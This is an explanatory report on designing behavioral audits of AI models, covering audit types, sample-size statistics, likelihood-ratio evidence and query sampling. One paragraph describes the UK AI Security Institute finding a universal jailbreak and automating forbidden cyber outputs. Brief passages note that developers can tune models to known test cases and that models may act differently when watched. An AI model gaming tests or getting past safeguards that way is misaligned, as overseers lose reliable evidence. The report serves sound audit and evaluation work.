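# Inspection depth and sampling design in audits of AI system behavior

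## What shallow, spot-check and deep audits are

An audit of AI model behavior tests what a model does when people use it. The auditor sends the model messages, compares its answers with a stated rule, and reports how often, or under what conditions, the model broke the rule. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that answers in ordinary language. The rule can be anything specific enough to check, such as giving no help with making weapons or stating a shop's returns policy correctly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, poses this question for each message in its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026): "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

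*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, which is close to the sense above. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean the examination of a whole organization, including its records, security and decision-making. Behavioral testing supplies part of the evidence in this broader kind of audit. It can also be done on its own, since anyone with an account can test a public product.

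Developers commission audits of their own models. Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A business that builds a product on another company's model may want an audit before customers use it, and a regulator may bring in auditors after an incident. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who rely on the results without taking part in the audit. They also warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Developers may also give less access than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot program described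 in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) appeared much more restrictive.

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). Readers of an audit report therefore have to work out how much the auditor examined, and how.

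### Why an audit is always a sample

A language model builds its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same message can therefore get different answers if it is sent twice. The model may follow the rule on the first attempt and break it on the fourth, so a single attempt shows only one of the answers it might have given.

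There are also far too many possible messages to test them all. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000^10, or 10^30, different ten-word strings. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully understand an AI system from its inputs and outputs alone, and that evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant.

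Considering only the messages that people will really send doesn't help much either. If an assistant answers a million messages a year, an audit of 1,000 equals 0.1% of a year's volume. The audit's buyer cares about future messages, and by the time those are sent, the model, the software around it or its users' habits may have changed. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

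One advantage of auditing an AI system is that the auditor can question it repeatedly at little cost, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Each recorded answer is real, but it is evidence about how the system would answer other messages only to the extent that the auditor's sample resembles them, and only if the model behaves the same under test as in use. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behavior in practice is therefore too strong.

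### The basic terms

A query is one message sent to the audited model. A turn is one query and the model's answer, and a conversation is a series of turns in which the model's input includes the earlier turns. In a single-turn test, the auditor sends one query, records the answer and starts a new conversation.

A failure is an answer or action that breaks the rule the audit tests, as decided by a stated scoring rule. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and its assistant tells a customer "about a month", one scorer will pass the answer and another will fail it, unless the scoring rule already covers such approximations. The judge is the person or model that applies the scoring rule. Large audits mostly use a model, because paying people to read tens of thousands of answers would be too expensive.

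The failure rate is the share of queries that end in a failure, or the share of conversations if the auditor says so. It applies only to the sampling frame, which is the list or source from which the auditor drew the queries. A stratum is a part of the frame that the auditor samples separately, such as the queries in one language or on one topic.

Attack success rate is a different quantity, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed in making the model fail. An attack success rate of 40% may come from a week of work by specialists, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary customer will encounter a failure. Readers are likely to compare the two percentages when a report places them side by side, but the comparison is meaningless.

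An audit, or part of one, has a clean result when it finds no failure. Brundage and colleagues give an example for the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels: in a three-week evaluation through the model's API, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This states the auditors' time and access, but a reader would also need to know how many queries they ran and how they chose them.

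### What the word "depth" mixes together

People call an audit deep because it used many queries, because experts spent weeks on it, or because the auditors could see inside the model. These properties are separate, so an audit can be strong in one and weak in the others. Five such properties affect what an audit can catch.

The number of queries limits how rare a failure the auditor can expect to find. In tests where the model works at a long task, results also depend on the budget the model is given. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. That test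 measured what the model could do, not how often it broke a rule, but the results of a behavior audit also apply only to the budget used. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state the turns, tokens and attempts allowed.

The choice of queries determines which behavior an audit examines. Ten thousand queries about delivery times give no information about medical advice. Casper and colleagues point out that tests based on inputs and outputs inherit the biases of whoever designed the inputs. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

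Conversation length affects which failures an audit can find. According to OpenAI, early evaluations treated the model as a chatbot that gives one answer to one question. Current models use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act inside larger workflows, so a failure may depend on something much earlier in the conversation.

An adaptive auditor uses the model's answers to choose the next query, and so can follow up on a hesitant or half-wrong answer that an auditor with a fixed list would only record. OpenAI uses the term "maximum elicitation" for testing that seeks the strongest performance or the worst failure a system can credibly produce within a defined budget, as opposed to one run through a standard setup. Because adaptively chosen queries don't represent normal use, the share of them that fail can't be used as a failure rate.

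The remaining property is the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while it answers), and can train the model further. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks and a more reliable search for unusual failures, and that further training can bring out dormant harmful abilities. They also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

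"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but the term has two easily confused meanings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), like the work of Casper and colleagues, uses it to mean a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having everything around the model, such as usage logs and standing instructions, but not the model's weights or training data. A company that runs its product on a rented model typically has this second kind of access.

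### Three kinds of audit

In a shallow audit, the auditor gives the model a fixed list of single-turn queries and scores the answers automatically. In a spot check, the auditor closely inspects a sample of real or realistic use, usually a small one. In a deep adversarial audit, the auditor tries to make the model fail by adapting to its answers over many turns.

| | Shallow audit | Spot check | Deep adversarial audit |
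|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Often thousands | Usually small | Varies; many queries may pursue one suspicion |
| Choice of queries | Fixed list | Sample of real or realistic use | Auditor's judgment, aimed at failure |
| Length of conversation | One turn | As long as the sampled conversations | Many turns |
| Adaptation to answers | None | None while sampling | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box is enough | Black-box, plus usage logs if the sample is of real use | Black-box at least; white-box helps |

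Shallow audits are useful because a fixed list of tests is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison between models or between versions of one model. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five existing sets of test queries on 24 models, covering six categories of risk that included violence, fraud and harassment. They did this because developers were reporting results on narrow selections of tests that differed from company to company. An adaptive audit would not have solved that problem, since it takes a different course with every model.

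Auditors disagree about how much spot checks can add. Chiodo distrusts test environments and told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads the research nonprofit Transluce, was not convinced by sampling random interactions for people to evaluate, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. The two positions are compatible, because a sample of real use is the most direct evidence of what users encounter today but contains nothing they have not yet tried.

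OpenAI gives an example of a deep adversarial audit from the UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then built software that preserved the pattern from turn to turn and drew forbidden content from the model across the malicious cybersecurity queries OpenAI had supplied. The finding establishes that a determined expert could break the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often anyone would.

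### A shop assistant with three faults

A fictional household goods shop illustrates the differences. Its website has a chat assistant that answers a million queries a year. The shop rents the model from a developer and has added its own instructions and product catalog. It can read the assistant's logs but cannot see inside the model. The assistant has three faults that neither the shop nor its auditor knows about.

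Fault A is a wrong answer, such as a misquoted delivery charge, in 1% of ordinary queries. These queries, about orders, deliveries and returns, make up nearly all of the traffic. Over a year the fault produces about 10,000 wrong answers, most of them only a nuisance. Any of the three kinds of audit could encounter it. A shallow audit needs only a list that includes ordinary questions and a judge that has the right answers, and a spot check of the logs will include such questions. A deep adversarial audit may come across Fault A by chance, but an auditor looking for something dangerous could easily overlook a wrong delivery charge.

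Fault B is rarer and much worse. Some customers ask whether they can use two cleaning products together, and in 1 of 50 such queries the assistant recommends a combination that gives off poisonous gas. Queries of this kind form a stratum of 0.05% of traffic, so the fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 queries, or about ten times a year. A small spot check of all traffic will usually contain no query from this stratum. A shallow audit could find the fault if its author thought to write enough queries about cleaning products. A deep adversarial audit could also find it if the auditor suspects the fault, because the auditor can stay on the topic, vary the products and the wording, and follow up any answer that looks careless.

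Fault C never appears in the first 14 turns of a conversation. From turn 15 onward, the assistant has a 1% chance on each turn of promising a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A spot check could catch this if the auditor samples whole conversations and some customers talk for that long. A deep adversarial audit could catch it if the auditor keeps conversations going past turn 14, which someone who starts again after every refusal may never do. A shallow audit cannot find Fault C, even with a million queries, because each of its conversations ends after the first turn.

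## How many queries are needed before finding nothing means something

An audit that finds no errors can support a claim such as "the assistant answers fewer than 1% of ordinary queries wrongly, with 95% confidence". The auditor needs the tolerable rate (1%), the confidence level (95%) and the unit (the query) before working out how many queries to run.

### Setting the tolerable rate and the unit

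The easiest way to set a tolerable rate is to decide how many failures a year would be acceptable and divide that by the number of queries expected in a year. The household goods shop might accept 5,000 misquoted delivery charges a year, which is 0.5% of its million queries. It would be unlikely to accept even one recommendation a year that would produce poisonous gas if followed, so its tolerable rate for that failure is below one in a million.

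The number of queries matters as much as the severity of a failure. People send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. At the same rate, a shop that gets a million queries a year would see about one failure a year.

The same model's failure rate can look different depending on the unit. If an assistant fails on 0.1% of queries and a customer sends 20 queries a year, the customer has about a 2% chance of seeing a failure that year, assuming failures occur at random. Reports of 0.1% per query and 2% per customer per year may therefore describe the same assistant.

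Published results often leave unclear what is being counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the company's published description of the model. Anthropic put 328 test prompts to the model and, for four of them (1.2%), found a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, therefore can't be worked out from the card. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

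### The vocabulary of financial auditing

Financial auditors have worked with samples for decades, and their standards supply most of the terms an AI auditor needs. A typical task is to check whether a company approves its invoices properly when there are too many to read. Auditors call an invoice without the required approval a "deviation", which corresponds to a failure in an AI audit.

The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, publishes the UK version of the international standard on audit sampling, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Under the standard, the auditor sets a tolerable rate of deviation and seeks assurance that the actual rate does not exceed it. The auditor also estimates an expected rate beforehand, from knowledge of the company or from a small number of items. An auditor who expects some deviations needs a larger sample than one who expects none. If the expected rate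 is unacceptable, the auditor will normally skip the test.

Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads an auditor to a different conclusion from the one they would reach by examining everything. A sample can make a bad system look good or a good one look bad, and the first error is more serious for an auditor. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, and a larger sample does not reduce it. *AS 2315*, the equivalent standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. This check will never reveal debts that the company left out. Similarly, single-turn queries will never reveal Fault C, because it starts at turn 15.

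Both standards also cover items the auditor can't examine, for instance because the company has lost the paperwork. If no suitable alternative check exists, such an item ordinarily counts as a deviation in a test of controls. AI auditors face the same problem when a query times out or an answer breaks off halfway. Dropping those cases may hide failures, so the report should at least count them.

### How much other evidence can reduce the sample

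A test of behavior is rarely the only protection against a fault, and financial auditors have a way to account for the others. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) divides the risk of a wrong audit opinion into three parts. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to error without any safeguards. Control risk is the risk that the company's safeguards fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. The higher the inherent and control risks are, the lower the auditor has to make the detection risk.

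AS 2315 turns this into a formula, the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss the error, and TD is the allowable risk that the detailed test of the sample misses it. In the standard's example, AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, so TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%.

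Suppose the shop applies the same figures to its assistant. It assumes that the model has a fault, believes that a separate filter would stop the bad answers half the time, and believes that the developer's tests would miss the fault 30% of the time. It can then accept a 33% chance that its own audit finds nothing. For a tolerable rate of 1%, that takes 110 clean queries, against 299 if the shop relies on the audit alone. (The next part derives these numbers.)

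The saving of 189 queries depends on the 50% and the 30%, which are both guesses unless someone has measured them. Multiplying them also assumes that the protections fail independently, but a filter built on a language model similar to the audited one may miss exactly the answers that the audited model gets wrong. The PCAOB describes the risk model as an aid to planning, not a complete formula, and the risk model treats non-sampling risk as negligible. An AI auditor has little reason to assume that, since the judge can misread answers. Unless someone has tested the filter and the developer's tests against known faults, it is safer to set CR and AP to 100%, which returns TD to 5%.

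### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose that the model fails on a share p of the queries in the sampling frame. If the auditor draws one query at random, the chance of no failure is 1 − p. For n independent draws, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is what remains:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To reach a detection probability of 95%, the auditor needs an n that brings (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

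n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 queries.

For small p, n is about 3/p, because the top of the fraction is almost exactly −3 and the bottom almost exactly −p. So if n queries find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30.

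| Failure rate | Failures per day at a billion queries | Clean queries needed for 95% | Clean queries needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Each step down the table, to a rarer behavior, takes ten times as many queries, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

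The formula doesn't include the total number of queries that users send. The PCAOB notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. So 299 clean queries support the same upper limit on the failure rate whether a model answers a million queries or a billion. The busier model needs a larger audit only because its users will usually want a lower tolerable rate.

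Fault A occurs in 1% of ordinary queries to the shop's assistant. If the auditor draws 300 of these queries at random and the judge has the right answers, the probability of detecting the fault is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. On average, the audit will find three wrong answers. Fault B occurs in 1 of 100,000 queries, so with the same 300 queries the auditor has a 0.3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 random queries, nearly a third of the shop's yearly traffic.

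Other industries face the same problem. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use. If 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a serious adverse reaction, the guideline accepts this as reasonable assurance that the one-year incidence is no greater than 3%, which is the rule of three. It does not expect trials before approval to characterize reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The RAND Corporation's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* calculates that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they meet a standard of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that death rate also gives 275 million miles.

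### What 95% confidence leaves open

If a system's failure rate is 1% or more, at least 95% of audits that run 299 queries would find a failure. A clean result from one such audit does not by itself mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the audit.

The upper limit is not a best estimate either. After 300 clean queries the limit is about 1%, and a shop that therefore plans for 10,000 wrong answers a year is treating a bad case as the likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits, though meant to be conservative, can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends stating openly what was known beforehand and combining it with the data using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

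Estimating the failure rate requires a starting distribution, called a prior, and supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 300 clean queries, a common prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives 0.17%. The prior strongly affects the estimate when an audit has found no failures. For a report that strangers will read, the upper limit is the better headline figure because readers can check it without accepting the auditor's prior. A shop deciding how many complaint handlers to hire needs the estimate instead.

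### Allowing one or two failures

An audit that passes a model only if it finds no failures will reject many good models. If the tolerable failure rate is 1% and a model's true rate is 0.1%, the model still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 queries.

Factories solved this problem with acceptance sampling, in which a plan sets the sample size and the largest number of defects at which the buyer still accepts the batch. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how to judge a plan by its operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true share of defects. A good plan has a steep curve, so it accepts nearly all good batches and rejects nearly all bad ones.

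The table gives three plans for a tolerable rate of 1%. In each, a model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Queries needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Running 174 more queries cuts the chance of rejecting the better model from 26% to 8%, which is worthwhile if a rejection causes weeks of delay.

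The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO 2026) gives similar plans. With a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence, an auditor can examine 45 items and allow no deviations, 78 and allow one, or 105 and allow two. Under the manual, auditors choose the plan in advance, and an auditor who finds too many deviations may not simply enlarge the sample and look up the new total in the same table. Suppose an AI auditor runs 299 queries, finds one failure, adds 174 queries and passes the model if those produce no failures. The chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes rises from 5% to 7.6%, because it can now pass at either stage. Tests that let the auditor stop or continue along the way need limits designed for that purpose, which the audit designs near the end of this report include.

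Allowing failures makes sense for Fault A, where a wrong delivery charge costs little, but not for Fault B, where even one answer in 473 that recommends a poisonous combination is intolerable. GAO requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they find, including those within the permitted number.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

Detection probability is the chance that an audit would catch a bad model. It doesn't account for how often a good model would pass the same audit. If good and bad models would both usually pass, passing is weak evidence that a model is good. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, bases the analysis on a comparison of these two pass rates.

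An audit might use 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result, meaning no failures. A model that fails on 0.05% has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio of the clean result is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, and lower ratios favor the safer model more strongly. A reader who gave the two models even odds before the audit should lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

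The same 520 prompts are far more informative when failure rates are higher. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, so a reader who began with even odds should lower the probability of the 1% rate to about 7%.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result of a test can produce within a fixed budget. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence for safety that the test can give, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling in that direction. Regrouping or relabeling the answers afterwards can't raise the ceiling.

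The ceiling leads to a formula for the sample size. Let p be the failure rate of the worse model and r × p that of the better one, and let τ be the likelihood ratio that the reader requires. Then, for small p:

n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p × (1 − r))

To halve the odds that the model being tested is the worse of two (τ = 0.5), when the better one fails half as often (r = 0.5), an auditor needs 138 prompts without a failure if the worse model's failure rate is 1%, 1,386 if it is 0.1% and 138,629 if it is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that an auditor can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts, which is too few to halve the odds for any failure rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging their test lists for such failures and rely on other kinds of evidence.

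Fault B, at 1 in 100,000, lies just below this boundary. But the boundary depends on the alternative that the auditor chooses. If the acceptable model fails a tenth as often as the bad one, instead of half as often, the boundary falls to about 0.8 in 100,000, and roughly 77,000 prompts are enough to test for Fault B. If it fails half as often but a stricter reader wants the odds cut to a tenth, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000. The budget of 100,000 prompts can also grow as queries get cheaper. Kaur's theorem is sound, but the figure of 1.4 in 100,000 is an example of its use and not a general limit on testing.

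Kaur derives the required ratio τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be and the odds before the test. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. A test with no failures must then include 915 prompts to reach that ratio at a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

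The same method gives the weight of a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favor of the worse model. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, at 0.63 bits compared with 0.38.

A clean result and a single failure provide equal evidence at a failure rate of about 0.13% for 520 prompts, and about 0.0007% for 100,000. At lower rates the failure provides more evidence (266 times as much at 0.001% with 520 prompts), and at higher rates the clean result does. Kaur presents this as a defense of ordinary test lists, because at a rate of 1% a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times the evidence of one failure.

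That comparison is easy to misread. If the worse model fails on 1% of prompts, it would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and the better model would produce two or three. Observing only one failure is therefore evidence for the better model, as Kaur acknowledges, and observing none is unsurprisingly stronger evidence for it. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than no failures only when the worse model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

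All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the auditor instead wants to know whether the model can produce a certain output, such as working instructions for a weapon, one reproducible example is nearly decisive. No feasible number of clean queries comes close to proving that it can't, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would also pass.

### Eight test suites against the arithmetic

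Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. None has enough prompts to do this for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

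Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated tests in which one model failed on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. The chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, the largest suite. An 80% chance, the usual standard in research, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. When a developer uses 500 prompts to claim that its failure rate has halved, the difference will often be random variation.

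Kaur did not run any of the suites on a model. The calculations use only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates, so they do not assess the quality of the prompts. Some of the eight suites do not measure harm. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of safety claim.

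### Evidence from adaptive testing

The method extends to deep adversarial audits if each trial is a whole series of messages rather than a single one. An expert who sends 100 messages, each in response to the last answer, has run one trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. A second trial starts afresh with another tester or another random starting point, and nothing carries over from the first. Counting the 100 messages as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

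The evidence from an unsuccessful attack campaign depends on how likely the campaign was to break an unsafe model and how likely it was to break an acceptably safe one. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the campaign has a 0.1 chance of being unsuccessful against the unsafe model and a 0.9 chance against the safe one. An unsuccessful campaign therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

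If the campaign breaks both kinds of model 90% of the time, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence, since it was equally unlikely against either. If it breaks one kind 90% of the time and the other 85%, five unsuccessful campaigns yield 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single unsuccessful campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. Readers therefore can't tell from an attack success rate alone how much evidence an unsuccessful attack provides. A successful attack also gives the developer a specific failure to repair, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

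Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and did not measure them. To measure them, an auditor needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The shop could prepare a copy of its assistant that recommends dangerous mixtures in 1 of 50 questions about combining cleaning products, and give it to testers who don't know about the change. If 9 of 10 campaigns find the fault, the first rate is about 0.9, though ten campaigns leave a wide margin of error. The second rate is harder to measure because the auditor needs a model already known to be acceptable. If the auditor knows only that this rate is at most 0.3, using 0.3 gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests find the faults in them.

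### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formulas require independent trials, but the queries don't have to be equally likely to produce a failure. If the auditor draws queries at random from the frame and takes one answer to each, p is the average failure rate over the frame, and the formulas hold even if a few queries cause most of the failures.

This calculation stops holding when the auditor reuses queries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which each model answered each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts produced a failure every time. In an extreme case, 1% of prompts would always fail and the rest never would. An auditor who sent 100 prompts three times each would then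 have 300 answers but only a 63% chance of finding a failure. Sending 300 different prompts would raise that chance to 95%. Close variants of a prompt cause a milder form of the same problem, and a later section gives the correction for both.

A large sample from the wrong source doesn't help either. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A clean result on such a list limits how often the system could fail on prompts of that kind, but not in ordinary use without a further assumption. The comparison covers only ordinary messages, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

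The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, because it determines what p is. If the shop's auditor sees the answer "about a month" and only then decides that approximations are acceptable, a failure goes uncounted and the calculated confidence no longer applies. The FRC standard requires the auditor to have a clear understanding of what counts as a deviation when designing the sample.

An auditor can legitimately choose a broader rule in advance, and doing so can reduce the number of queries needed to find signs of a rare fault. The shop could count as a failure any answer about combining cleaning products that lacks a safety warning. If 1 in 5 of those answers lacks a warning, while 1 in 50 makes a dangerous recommendation, failures under the broader rule make up 1 in 10,000 of all queries. The auditor then needs about 30,000 random queries for a 95% chance of finding one, a tenth of the earlier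 number. A missing warning is less serious than a dangerous recommendation, but finding one helps the auditor decide where to look. If no warning is missing in 30,000 queries, the upper limit on dangerous recommendations is still 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, unless the auditor also knows how often the two failures occur together.

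## Choosing which queries to ask

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only if the auditor draws queries at random from a sampling frame. Many auditors instead write the queries themselves, reuse existing ones, or search for queries that cause failures. An auditor can report a failure rate for actual use only if every query in that use had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Convenience lists

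The easiest queries to obtain come from an existing list, such as a public test suite or a colleague's collection of awkward questions. The list's author did not sample them from the assistant's traffic, so no formula can correct for how they were chosen. If the assistant fails on 3 of 520 listed queries, the auditor may report that count and compare it with last month's, but may not present 0.6% as the failure rate in actual use.

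Prompts that earlier models answered badly will not necessarily cause problems for a new model, so testing on them can mislead even about whether a misbehavior has become more or less common. OpenAI tests new models on a set of such prompts, taken from real user messages and called "Challenging Prompts". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examined 13 cases in which a misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release. The Challenging Prompts showed the correct direction of change in 7 of them, about what chance would give, while a random sample of ordinary conversations did so in 12.

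### Random samples of real use

If the auditor draws queries at random from the logs, the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in those logs. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of queries drawn. With 1,000 queries and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%.

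The estimate covers only what the logs contain. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers and other companies' software. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic, and any audit report should list its exclusions in the same way.

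The choice between drawing queries directly and drawing conversations first also matters. Suppose that 99% of the shop's conversations contain 2 queries and 1% contain 30. About 7% of all queries then come at turn 15 or later, where Fault C occurs. An auditor who draws queries at random will reach those turns in about 7% of draws, but one who first draws a conversation at random and then one query from it will reach them in only about 0.5%.

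Some products generate several answers and show the user only the one an automatic scorer ranks highest. Auditors of these products should sample the answers users see, because the ranking can concentrate failures. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for models that predict the outcome of costly experiments. If such a model badly overrates a share p of candidates, and a search picks the top-rated of N, the chance of picking an overrated one can approach N × p. For example, if the model badly overrates 0.1% of candidates and the search covers 100, that chance can be nearly 10%. The same could happen with chatbot answers if the scorer overrates the bad ones.

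### Replaying recorded conversations

Logs contain only the current model's answers, so they are little help to an auditor who must judge its replacement before release. Williams and colleagues therefore replay old conversations with the new model. They cut a conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checks that answer for known kinds of misbehavior. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic to see how well the replays predicted the new model's behavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

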